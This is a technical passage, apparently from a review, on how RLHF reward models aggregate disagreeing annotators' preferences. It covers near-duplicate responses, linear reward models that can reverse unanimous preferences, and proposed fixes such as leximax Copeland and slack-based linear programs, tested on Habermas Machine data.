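The researchers tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also simulated the annotators. Of these annotators, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. For each of 1,000 comparisons, the researchers drew two topics at random, had the model write a new description for each, and asked a simulated annotator to choose. A second dataset of 1,000 comparisons added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-duplicate of food.

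If the annotators had followed these orders exactly, the Borda sums would have been 1.1 for romance, 1.0 for art and 0.9 for food. Adding restaurants changes the sums to 1.5, 1.7 and 1.4, so art should overtake romance. The reward models were small neural networks that scored a description from its embedding. Averaged over 20 runs, the models with ordinary training scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second, as predicted.

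With the weighted loss, the average score of each topic stayed roughly the same across the two datasets. To estimate the weights, the researchers scattered 100,000 random points in a cube and counted how many fell nearest to each description. Each dataset has about 2,000 descriptions, so the average count was about 50 points. Because the cube may include many points that match no reasonable answer, the researchers repeated the test using only the space near real descriptions. Romance again came first on both datasets.

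In the experiment, which uses text rather than abstract points, the problem occurs and the repair works as the theory predicts. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. They told the model which topics to write about and chose annotators whose preferences form a cycle. Without assigned topics, the model's descriptions of Paris might be far more alike.

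### Near-copies that annotators do not treat alike

The proof assumes that the difference in how much an annotator likes two responses is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those responses. It also assumes that annotators choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so an annotator who likes two responses almost equally chooses each about half the time.

The running example breaks the second assumption if C is a rewording of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A beats B 60–40, but adding C puts B ahead because everyone prefers B to C. B stays ahead even when A has a weight of one half and B and C have one quarter each, with a weighted win rate of 0.575 against 0.55 for A.

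B still leads under these weights if more than 90% of annotators prefer it to C. Without weights, 80% is enough for B to lead, so weighting helps a little. If annotators always pick the response they like better, however small the difference, even a trivial change of wording will produce a 100% share, so the guarantee holds only if their choices are somewhat random.

How much annotators like a response can also change sharply with a small change in its embedding. Two answers about a medicine may differ only in the dose, with one recommending 5 milligrams and the other 50. Their embeddings may be very close, but every annotator who knows the subject will prefer the same answer.

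Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative, mainly because a freshly sampled response usually appears in only one comparison, while their theorem assumes many comparisons for every pair. Grouping would also settle the running example in A's favor, since A beats the group of B and C by 60–40. But B and C would then share a score even though everyone prefers B, which is harmless if they differ only by a comma but dangerous if they recommend different doses of a drug.

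### Choosing the distance and the space

The weights depend on which responses count as close and on how far the space of possible responses extends. With the shares of A, B and D above, A wins only if D has less than 40% of the weight. Suppose the embedding puts A at 0.1, B at 0.3 and D at 0.6 on a line. If the space runs from 0 to 0.7, D's weight is 36% and A wins. If it runs from 0 to 1, D's weight is 55% and B wins, even though the list contains no copies. Halpern and colleagues note that the method avoids having to find duplicates but requires specifying when responses are close.

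Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, also object to how the weights divide between neighbours. In the square, the original at (1,1) drops from 0.375 to 0.025 while its near-copy gets 0.395. The split hardly matters if annotators treat both texts alike, because only the pair's total weight affects the scores. But in the running example, B overtakes A once C has more than a fifth of the weight, so the exact positions of two nearly identical texts can decide the winner.

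Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no weighting can treat symmetric responses equally, keep a cluster's total weight fixed when copies join it, and give near-identical responses near-equal weights. Suppose one response stands alone and three form a tight cluster, with two of the three much closer to each other than to the third. Holding totals fixed gives the lone response a half, the third member of the cluster a quarter, and the close pair an eighth each. Shrinking the cluster doesn't change these weights, so its members can be almost identical and still get unequal weights.

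Their own method drops the fixed totals. It draws a ball around each response and divides each point in the ball equally among all the responses whose balls cover that point. Near-copies then get similar weights, and a new copy takes weight mostly from its neighbours. They designed the method for benchmarks that combine many overlapping tests. Someone still has to choose the distance measure and the size of the balls.

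Developers should leave the duplicates in for some purposes. Identity Preference Optimization, for instance, is meant to produce responses that annotators prefer to the starting model's. If the starting model gives some version of D half the time, then B is more likely than A to improve on what users currently get, so B should rank higher. Reweighting would compare B with responses that the model rarely or never produces.

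## Reward models that overrule a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem, the result on single labels and the repair for near-duplicates all assume that training can set each response's score freely. Scores set this way always agree with a unanimous preference under the Borda theorem's sampling conditions. But a reward model that computes every score from shared parameters can rank a response above another that every annotator prefers, even when training finds the exact minimum of the loss and every annotator has ranked every response.

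### Scores as weighted sums of features

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest reward model of this kind. It describes each response y by a list of d numbers, its features x(y), and scores it by

r(y) = θ₁ · x₁(y) + … + θ_d · x_d(y)

The features are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θ, which are the same for every response. In a common design, a pretrained language model similarly turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and a final layer computes their weighted sum. The linear model is a simplification, because developers usually adjust the language model's parameters as well. In the paper, each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights, so the reward model could reproduce any single annotator's ranking exactly.

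With two features, a linear reward model can give any score differences to three responses that do not lie on one line. More generally, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that d features allow every ranking of up to d + 1 responses unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. A model with thousands of features can therefore usually rank about six responses to one prompt in any order. But a training set covers many thousands of prompts, and the model must use the same weights for all of them.

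Once responses outnumber features, some rankings cannot be produced by any set of weights. If a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three responses, the middle one can never come first. Sometimes no weights produce the majority's ranking even though each annotator's own ranking can be produced. Suppose there are three features, and six responses each have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. A seventh, a compromise, has 1/4 on every feature. Three annotators each care mainly about a different feature, so each puts the response with 1 on that feature first and the compromise second. At least two of the three prefer the compromise to each other response, so it is the Condorcet winner. But its score is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the other six responses has that largest absolute weight as its score. For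 this reason the paper requires pairwise-majority consistency only when some set of weights would produce the majority's ranking.

### A pair that training gets backwards

The paper proves that, in this model, training guarantees neither unanimity nor pairwise-majority consistency. The theorem covers losses of the form ℓ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), summed over all comparisons, where ℓ can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses qualify, as does the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization if the scores are linear. For each such loss, training violates both axioms on some set of responses and annotators. The annotators in the theorem supply complete rankings, so asking each person for more comparisons does not remove the problem.

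This version of the paper's construction uses the running example's split of three annotators against two. The two features are detail and warmth. Three annotators give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, so they like both but like warmth much more. The other two give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0, so they dislike detail and ignore warmth. X′, Y′ and Z′ are near-copies of the responses X, Y and Z.

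| Response | Detail | Warmth | Score for the three | Score for the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| X′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Y′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five annotators prefer Z′ to Z. Three of them like its extra warmth, and the other two like its lack of detail. On each of the remaining 14 pairs they split three to two. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry fit when every pair appears equally often, with weights of 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for warmth. Z scores above Z′, and the fitted model predicts that 49.6% of annotators prefer Z′, although all of them do. The fit also violates pairwise-majority consistency. The three annotators who like warmth form a majority and share a single ranking. Weights of 1 and 4 would produce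 that ranking, but training returns a different one.

The cause is easiest to see without the copies. Each pair among X, Y and Z splits 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the scores evenly, with X 0.27 above Y and Y 0.27 above Z. X and Y differ by one unit of detail, so detail gets a weight of 0.27. Y and Z differ by one unit of detail and one of warmth. Detail accounts for the whole gap, so warmth gets a weight of zero. The three annotators prefer Y to Z mainly for its warmth, but their votes don't record the reason for a preference or its strength.

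Adding the copies raises the weight on warmth only to 0.09. Z′ has 0.1 less detail than Z and 0.05 more warmth, so it scores higher only if warmth has more than twice the weight of detail. The best weights that meet this condition would raise the total loss over the 15 pairs by about 0.007, from 10.19, so training overrules five annotators for a tiny improvement in fit. If they had compared Z with Z′ three times as often as any other pair, Z′ would have scored higher.

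The published proof here gives the majority group weights of (1, 1), which put Z above Z′ and so do not produce the group's stated ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value that can be corrected. The theorem holds with weights of (1, 2/δ), which produce the stated ranking when Z′ lies at (−ε, δε). In the table, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, so the corrected weights are 1 and 4.

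The proof for other losses also picks a majority share for which the best weights on X, Y and Z favour detail, then places Z′ so that these weights rank it below Z. If the copies sat exactly on the originals, the total loss would be four times the loss for X, Y and Z plus a constant, so the best weights would be the same. The best weights change continuously as the copies move, so Z′ still ranks below Z when the copies are close enough to the originals.

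### Disagreement as a limit on the weights

If all the annotators had shared one ranking, the trained reward model would have matched it, because larger weights would have kept lowering the loss. When annotators disagree, larger weights can raise the loss. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the preferred response leads by 0.4. A lead of 4 raises the loss to 1.62. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that when the disputed pairs differ in every direction of the feature space, this effect keeps the weights small in every direction. They compare the limit to a finite budget. Comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that come up often, affect the loss most and so have the most influence on the weights.

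The pair Z and Z′ has little influence because the two responses are so close. The fitted weights have a length of 0.24 and the responses are 0.11 apart, so weights of that length can separate their scores by at most 0.027. Even then, the pair's loss would be 0.68, compared with 0.70 under the actual fit. Training can reduce the loss much more on the twelve pairs that compare different types of response.

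Hollender and Kraiczy show that limiting a reward model's weights can make it reverse a unanimous preference even when there is only one annotator. In their example, the three responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator's weights are 0.2 and 1. The annotator's scores are therefore 0.2, 0 and 0.08, which rank the third response above the second. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best fit has weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. Its scores are 1.00, 0 and −0.09, which rank the second response above the third.

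The annotator's weights, rescaled to the same length as the fitted weights, have a total loss of 1.89, compared with 1.34 for the fit. The first response beats the other two and differs from them almost entirely in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes both wins large. Even weights pointing straight along the difference between the second and third responses would lower the loss on that comparison only from 0.69 to 0.62, so training reduces the loss on the other two comparisons at its expense.

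Without the limit, training would increase the weights until the model got all three comparisons right. Developers often impose such a limit by penalizing large weights or stopping training early.

Hollender and Kraiczy also reduce the original construction from six responses to four by copying only one of them. Four is the fewest possible with two features, complete comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss, because the reward model can produce any score differences among three responses that do not lie on one line.

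### Larger reward models fail on larger datasets

A reward model more flexible than a weighted sum can still overrule a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but let the reward model be any polynomial of a fixed degree, so it could, for example, reward a moderate amount of detail and penalise an excess. They prove that unanimity and pairwise-majority consistency can still fail for Bradley–Terry and every other loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero. Two features and three annotators are enough to produce these failures.

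The proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for polynomials of degree d, which is eight for degree two and 112 for degree ten. All but two of them lie on d straight lines, with d + 1 on each. With this arrangement, only one polynomial of the allowed degree can give the responses their best scores, and it is minus the sum of the two features. The two remaining responses are very close together, and one is slightly better on both features. Every annotator prefers that one, but the polynomial scores it lower.

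A second theorem covers small neural networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces a negative result with zero. For every width of two or more units, there is a finite range for the parameters within which the best network violates unanimity on some dataset. The construction needs 27 responses for two units and 1,683 for ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks on fixed features and to transformers, the kind of network used in language models.

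These results show that for any reward model of fixed size, some dataset is large and awkward enough to make it overrule a unanimous preference. They do not imply that a given dataset will do this to a large model. A network with enough parameters can fit any scores on its training data, and it then respects unanimous preferences for the same reason as with free scores. But developers who stop training early to help the model generalise give up some of its freedom to respect each unanimous preference.

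### Features that merge or separate responses

These constructions take the features as given and differ in how they weight them. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask what happens when the features change. Two responses with identical features must get the same score, so the features determine which responses count as different alternatives.

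They start from the lowest loss that any model could reach by predicting the exact share of annotators on every pair. A reward model's loss above that minimum splits into two parts. To define them, write P for the actual share and P_f for the average share over all pairs that look the same to the reward model:

excess loss = average of KL(P, P_f) + average of KL(P_f, predicted share)

The first part, which Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, measures what the features leave out. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the shares that the features capture are from those that any set of scores could produce.

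In the running example, suppose the features cannot tell B from C. The trained model then fits the two 60% shares exactly but predicts an even split between B and C. The excess loss over the three pairs is 0.69, all of it embedding loss. If the features do separate B from C, the excess falls to 0.33, all of it agreement cost, because no scores fit all three shares. The model reproduces the unanimous preference for B over C only with the finer features, which also change the winner from A to B.

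Dong and colleagues use a Condorcet cycle to illustrate the same split. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the annotators. If the features merge A with C, every vote share the model can distinguish averages to one half, and equal scores fit perfectly. If the features separate all three responses, no scores can fit the cycle, and equal scores are still the best fit. The total excess is 0.057 per pair in both cases, but it is embedding loss in the first and agreement cost in the second.

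Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss, with one term for each part. As the features become more detailed, the embedding term never increases, and a lower bound on the term that counts cycles never decreases. They extend the split to Direct Preference Optimization. They also ran tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that both the least and the most detailed features can be suboptimal.

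However, on the same data, the best fit with richer features can never have a higher total than the best fit with poorer ones, since the richer features can reproduce the poorer model's scores. The agreement cost can therefore rise by no more than the embedding loss falls. If the total is lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, the cause must be something else, such as training that stops before reaching the best fit. The exact split is still useful because it separates two reasons for a poor fit, only one of which calls for a larger reward model.

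Training the features and the scores together may not settle on the right amount of detail. Dong and colleagues study repeated rounds in which the developer refits both and then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses. Each round raises the probability of any response that scores well compared with the others. The probabilities stop changing only when all the remaining responses have the same score, at which point the reward model no longer ranks anything. This argument applies when each round starts from the previous policy. A penalty for moving away from the original model could stop the process earlier.

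### How often it happens

The theorems show that violations are possible, but not how common they are. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some measurements from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. For each question, five people ranked four such statements. The researchers used a general-purpose text encoder to turn each question and statement into 768 features, sometimes compressed these to fewer, and fitted one linear Bradley–Terry model to many questions at once.

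Each question adds three independent gaps between scores, so with 500 questions, at most 768 weights must produce 1,500 gaps. The table's third column gives this ratio. The last column gives the share of unanimous pairs that the fitted model reversed, averaged over repeated runs.

| Questions | Features | Score gaps per feature | Unanimous pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 12 | 14.9% |
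| 100 | 50 | 6 | 11.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 5.7% |
| 500 | 150 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 500 | 250 | 6 | 6.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 3 | 3.3% |
| 500 | 768 | 2 | 2.2% |

Violations become rarer, as the theory predicts, when the number of features approaches the number of gaps. With all 768 features, the model reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs, compared with 22.7% of pairs decided by a non-unanimous majority. So violations of unanimity also occur outside the constructed examples, at least in linear models.

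The experiment's design limits what these rates imply for a deployed reward model. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the pairs they had trained on, and reversals would probably be more common on unseen pairs. But they also limited every weight to between −1 and 1 and the fitting procedure to 100 steps. Either restriction alone can cause reversals, as the example with one annotator shows. They also kept the text encoder fixed, while most developers adjust the whole network, which gives them far more freedom to fit the data.

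Unanimity among five people is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because five people drawn at random from an evenly split population will all agree one time in 16. If people disagree because their judgments are noisy, a reward model trained on thousands of similar comparisons may be right to overrule five votes on one of them. If they disagree because their values differ, the model has ranked a statement below one that everyone in the group liked less, and the group gains nothing because no member preferred that ranking.

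Ordinary preference data with one label per pair doesn't show which preferences are unanimous. Developers expect their reward models to disagree with many of these labels, as InstructGPT's did, and some of those disagreements may have involved preferences that every contractor shared.

The effect of a reversal also depends on its size. In the example with detail and warmth, Z leads Z′ by 0.018, so with β = 5 the last stage of training would favour Z over Z′ by a factor of only 1.09. The proofs depend on pairs of near-copies, so the gaps they produce are always small. Such gaps do harm mainly when an important difference barely changes the features, as with the two medicine doses discussed earlier.

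### Written principles as voters

With many annotators, the unanimity axiom seldom applies. If 90% of a population prefers one response to another, five people drawn at random all agree on it 59% of the time, and 40 people only 1.5%. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the axiom to methods such as Constitutional AI, with each written principle as a voter. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity requires that a response that is better than another on all three get a higher score. It is hard to think of a reason to reject this requirement.

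Linear voters are also more plausible here. Research suggests that some broad concepts correspond roughly to directions in a language model's internal representation. If harmlessness is such a direction, a principle about harmlessness ranks responses by how far they lie along it. A person's taste is less likely to follow a single direction.

The simplest case of the polynomial construction, degree one, fits this reading directly. Suppose comparisons under the helpfulness principle have twice the weight of those under the harmlessness principle. The table below lists the features of four responses, with the Bradley–Terry fit in the last column.

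| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| M | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.53 |
| N | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.87 |

L is better than K on both principles but scores lower. The fitted weights are about −0.9 for helpfulness and −0.9 for harmlessness, so the reward model penalises both qualities it was meant to reward. Among K, M and N, more helpfulness always comes with more harm. The data favour the helpful responses by two to one, and training can produce that pattern by rewarding harm. The error extends to unseen responses, such as one at (−3, −3), which would score 5.6 despite being less helpful and more harmful than all four.

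However, small changes to the example would make the fit rank L above K. This would happen if L were better than K by more than about 0.013 on each principle, or if the data included a few comparisons in which one response is clearly better on both principles. Real datasets presumably contain many such comparisons.

Developers who train on principles can check for such reversals more easily than those who train on people's choices, because judging the same pair of responses by another principle takes little extra work. They can judge a sample of pairs by every principle, select the pairs on which all the judgments agree, and count how often the reward model prefers the other response.

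## Training rules designed to satisfy the axioms

Ordinary training can produce a linear reward model that ranks Z above Z′ even when all five annotators prefer Z′. Researchers have tried to prevent such reversals by changing the labels, replacing the loss with a different fitting procedure, or choosing which comparisons to collect.

### Majority labels on a linear model

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* first tries keeping one label per pair, the majority's, and fitting the weights θ to those labels alone:

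loss(θ) = Σ ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), summed over all pairs in which a majority prefers a to b

With free scores, training on majority labels implements Copeland's rule. With linear scores, it guarantees pairwise-majority consistency for any loss ℓ that never decreases and can fall below its value at zero, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, multiplying them by a large number widens every score gap and brings the loss on every pair as close to its minimum as we like. Weights that produce any other ranking get at least one pair backwards, and the loss on that pair is at least ℓ(0) however large the weights are. In the example with detail and warmth, weights of 1 and 4 produce the ranking that three of the five annotators share, so training on majority labels returns that ranking and puts Z′ above Z.

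The axiom requires nothing if the majorities form a cycle on even one prompt, or if no single set of weights fits the majorities on every prompt. In these cases, training on majority labels can reverse a unanimous preference. This can happen with the seven responses from the earlier example, where no weights can put the compromise first, and a new group of five annotators.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Humour | Copeland score |
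|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 6 |
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Warm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Funny | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Solemn | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Cold | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Terse | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the five annotators care almost only about warmth, with weights of 0.02, 1 and 0.01, and another two almost only about humour, with weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 1. The last dislikes all three qualities, with weights of −1, −1.01 and −1.02. Majority votes rank the responses in the order of the table, but no weights can put Balanced first. Bradley–Terry training on the majority labels gives weights of about 4.1, 2.5 and 1.1, so Detailed scores 4.1 and Balanced 1.9, even though all five annotators prefer Balanced to Detailed.

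A different loss would not help. The paper proves that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity on some set of annotators. In the example with seven responses, a linear rule has to put something other than Balanced first, and for each possible choice there is a group of annotators who all prefer Balanced. For Detailed, the group is the five annotators above. For Warm, it is two who care about detail, two who care about humour and one who dislikes everything, and a similar group exists for Funny. For Solemn, Cold or Terse, it is three people who each like a different quality. With suitable small weights, all these groups have the same majorities, so the rule receives the same input from each and its choice violates unanimity for at least one of them.

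### Copeland's rule with unanimous pairs protected

A rule that respects unanimity must therefore distinguish unanimous majorities from other majorities. The paper's rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among the remaining responses that some set of weights can put there while keeping the places already filled and ranking every unanimous pair in the agreed order.

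A linear program decides what the weights can do. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. The developer lists every pair in which a must rank above b and asks the solver for weights that satisfy

r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair on the list

The 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying the weights by a constant can raise any positive gap to at least 1. If the solver finds no such weights, the ranking is impossible.

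On the seven responses, the only unanimous pair is Balanced over Detailed, and the rule proceeds as follows.

1. Balanced has the highest Copeland score, so the rule tries it in first place. The solver finds no suitable weights, because one of the other six always scores at least as high.
2. Detailed is next, but it cannot come first because Balanced must rank above it. Warm passes, for instance with weights of 0, 4 and 0, and takes first place.
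3. Balanced passes for second place, followed by Detailed, Funny and Solemn.
4. Cold fails for sixth place. It could beat Terse only if detail had more weight than warmth, and then Warm could not rank above Detailed. Terse takes sixth place and Cold comes last.

The result is the ranking of the two annotators who care about warmth, and the rule needed nine linear programs to find it.

The paper proves that the rule satisfies four axioms:

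- Unanimity holds by construction.
- Pairwise-majority consistency holds because, if weights can produce the majority's ranking, that ranking is the Copeland ranking and passes every test.
- Majority consistency holds because a response that most annotators rank first has the highest Copeland score, and the ranking of any one of those annotators shows that weights can put it first.
- Winner monotonicity means that the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up. The change cannot raise a rival's Copeland score or make a new ranking possible.

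The list omits Condorcet consistency because no linear rule can always satisfy it. For example, Balanced is a Condorcet winner, but no choice of weights ranks it first.

The guarantees assume that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights. Any annotator's ranking then keeps all the unanimous pairs in order, so at least one ranking always passes. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the rule may be unable to fill even the first place, in which case it returns nothing.

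Annotators do not have to give complete rankings, because the rule uses only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority. The paper suggests estimating these from a sample, or fitting weights to each annotator's choices and using them to infer the rest of that annotator's ranking. Majorities are fairly easy to estimate unless the vote is close, but unanimity is not. If 2% of people prefer b to a, a sample of 20 people will all prefer a about two times in three, and the rule will treat the pair as unanimous. If different people judge different pairs, these accidental constraints can conflict with one another. A single careless click can also remove a constraint that should be there.

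The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses, so 2,000 responses could require about two million. The rule also determines only the order of the responses. Weights of 1.5, 8 and 0.5 and weights of 2, 100 and 1 both produce the ranking above, but Balanced leads Detailed by 1 with the first set and by 23.75 with the second. The last stage of training depends heavily on these gaps, so a developer would have to set them some other way.

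Other voting rules lose different properties when they must return a linear ranking. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. Its linear version satisfies ranking separability, meaning that if two datasets produce the same ranking, pooling them also produces that ranking, but it can violate unanimity. Adding the unanimous pairs as constraints fixes this but makes the rule lose separability. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality also violates separability. The paper's results are theoretical, and its stated aim was not to outperform existing training methods.

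### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators' rankings are linear. They allow each response c its own correction ε(c), which they call slack:

r(c) = θ · x(c) + ε(c)

Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, so a linear program is used to find the smallest ones. It minimises the sum of |ε(c)| over all responses, while requiring that r(a) exceed r(b) by at least a margin η whenever a majority prefers a to b, and that every weight lie between −1 and 1.

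On the seven responses with η = 0.1, the best solution has weights of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. These weights put the six responses other than Balanced in the majority's order, with consecutive scores exactly 0.1 apart. Balanced scores 0.1125 from its features, so it needs a correction of 0.2375 to reach 0.35 and come first.

When majorities form a cycle, no scores can satisfy all of them. Nasipuri and colleagues sort the responses by how many majority contests each one loses, fewest first, and drop only the majorities that contradict this order. If the program instead kept only the unanimous pairs whenever a cycle appeared, a single cycle anywhere in the data would discard all the other majorities too. Sorting never drops a unanimous pair. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has fewer losses and comes earlier.

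The corrected scores satisfy unanimity, pairwise-majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency on any data, and finding them takes one linear program. The size of the total correction also indicates how far the majority preferences are from any that a linear model can express, but it depends on the margin η. Halving η at least halves the smallest total correction, so a small total may only mean that the developer chose a small margin.

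### Scoring responses that nobody has compared

Each correction applies to only one response in the dataset. In the last stage of training, the policy generates new responses, which have features but no corrections, so they can be scored only by the linear part, θ · x. In the example, the linear part gives Detailed 0.25, Warm 0.15 and Balanced 0.1125, which again reverses the preference that all five annotators share.

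Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, which becomes

Σ |ε(c)| + λ · Σ u(a, b)

where u(a, b) is the amount by which the linear part falls short of the margin on a pair, or zero if it meets the margin. Ideally u would be 1 for each pair that the linear part gets wrong and 0 otherwise, so that the program counted mistakes. That version is too slow to solve, so they use the size of the shortfall instead.

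The parameter λ sets the penalty on a shortfall relative to a correction. In one example, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1 and λ = 0, the smallest total correction is 3.03, but the weight is slightly negative and the linear part reverses four of the six pairs. With λ = 30, the weight is positive, the total correction rises to 4.95, and the linear part reverses only two pairs. No weight can do better here. The total correction stays bounded as λ rises because the weights are bounded.

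The new term doesn't restore unanimity. The constraints come only from which response the majority prefers in each comparison, so the impossibility theorem covers the program's linear part, which must reverse a unanimous preference for some set of annotators.

### Results on group deliberation data

The main experiment used the same Habermas Machine data as the earlier counts of reversed unanimous pairs, with 500 questions at a time and all 768 features. Nasipuri and colleagues compared their two programs, one without the λ term and one with it, to a linear Bradley–Terry model. For each method, they measured the share of majority pairs that the linear part reversed, excluding the majorities they had dropped because of cycles.

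Bradley–Terry reversed 17.51% of these pairs, the program without the λ term reversed 1.59%, and the program with it reversed 1.39%. The reported 16.12% reduction is the difference in percentage points between Bradley–Terry and the program with the λ term. That program made 92% fewer reversals than Bradley–Terry.

The table compares Bradley–Terry (BT) with the full program on statements compressed to fewer features, the setting most favourable to the proposed method.

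| Questions | Features | All pairs reversed, BT | All pairs reversed, slack method | Unanimous pairs reversed, BT | Unanimous pairs reversed, slack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 31.3% | 28.0% | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 23.4% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 500 | 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
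| 500 | 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With 150 features, the advantage shrinks to about two percentage points. On 500 questions, the slack method also reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry in every test with 500 features or fewer. This is probably because Bradley–Terry training uses the vote counts. When two scores are equal, a 5–0 vote pushes them apart five times as strongly as a 3–2 vote. The slack program applies the same penalty for reversing either pair, so it reverses unanimous pairs as readily as narrow ones when it can't satisfy both.

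The comparison also favours the new method in other ways. The researchers scored each method on the pairs they had fitted it to and report no test on held-out questions. They scored the methods by reversed majorities, which their program tries to reduce directly and Bradley–Terry does not. They also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after 100 steps. They left out two obvious competitors, Bradley–Terry trained on majority labels and leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The results show that linear programming can fit majorities closely when there are many features, but they give little evidence about whether the fitted weights would rank new statements better.

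The researchers also ran tests on artificial data, with 11 voters ranking 50 responses that had 25 random features. They scattered the voters' rankings around one linear ranking and gradually increased the scatter. The full program reversed the fewest pairs at every level of scatter, and its lead over Bradley–Terry grew as the voters disagreed more. With six responses and five features, neither program reversed any pair, as expected, since a linear model can then produce any ranking.

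### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss, with every annotator's label, but change the data. In a linear model, the loss depends on a comparison between a and b only through the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of the difference determines which annotators prefer a, and its length affects how strongly the comparison influences the weights. The reversals in the earlier examples arose because some directions appeared more often than others or with longer differences.

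Ordinary training provably respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. The proof also requires a loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero, as Bradley–Terry's is, and at least two annotators whose weights point in different directions. The result covers every pair of responses, including pairs nobody has compared.

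The proof uses the symmetry of uniform comparisons, which are distributed the same way in every direction. An annotator's contribution to the loss therefore depends only on the length of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. A smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose the fitted weights reversed a pair that every annotator ranks the same way. Turning them towards the direction that everyone prefers, without changing their length, can reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. This would lower the loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

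For the Bradley–Terry loss, the best weights point in the direction of the average of the annotators' weights, after each annotator's weights are rescaled to length 1. In the example with detail and warmth, the weights of the three annotators become 0.24 and 0.97, and those of the other two stay at −1 and 0. The average is −0.25 for detail and 0.58 for warmth. With these weights, Z′ scores 0.05 and Z scores 0, so the reward model ranks Z′ above Z, as all five annotators do.

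These weights violate pairwise-majority consistency because they rank Y′ first, while the three annotators who form a majority rank X first. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that every strictly convex loss of this kind fails the axiom on some set of annotators, even with uniform data, but they doubt that a developer should want the axiom here. If two groups have different weights, the axiom requires the reward model to switch entirely from one group's weights to the other's when the first group's share falls from 51% to 49%, whereas an average would change gradually.

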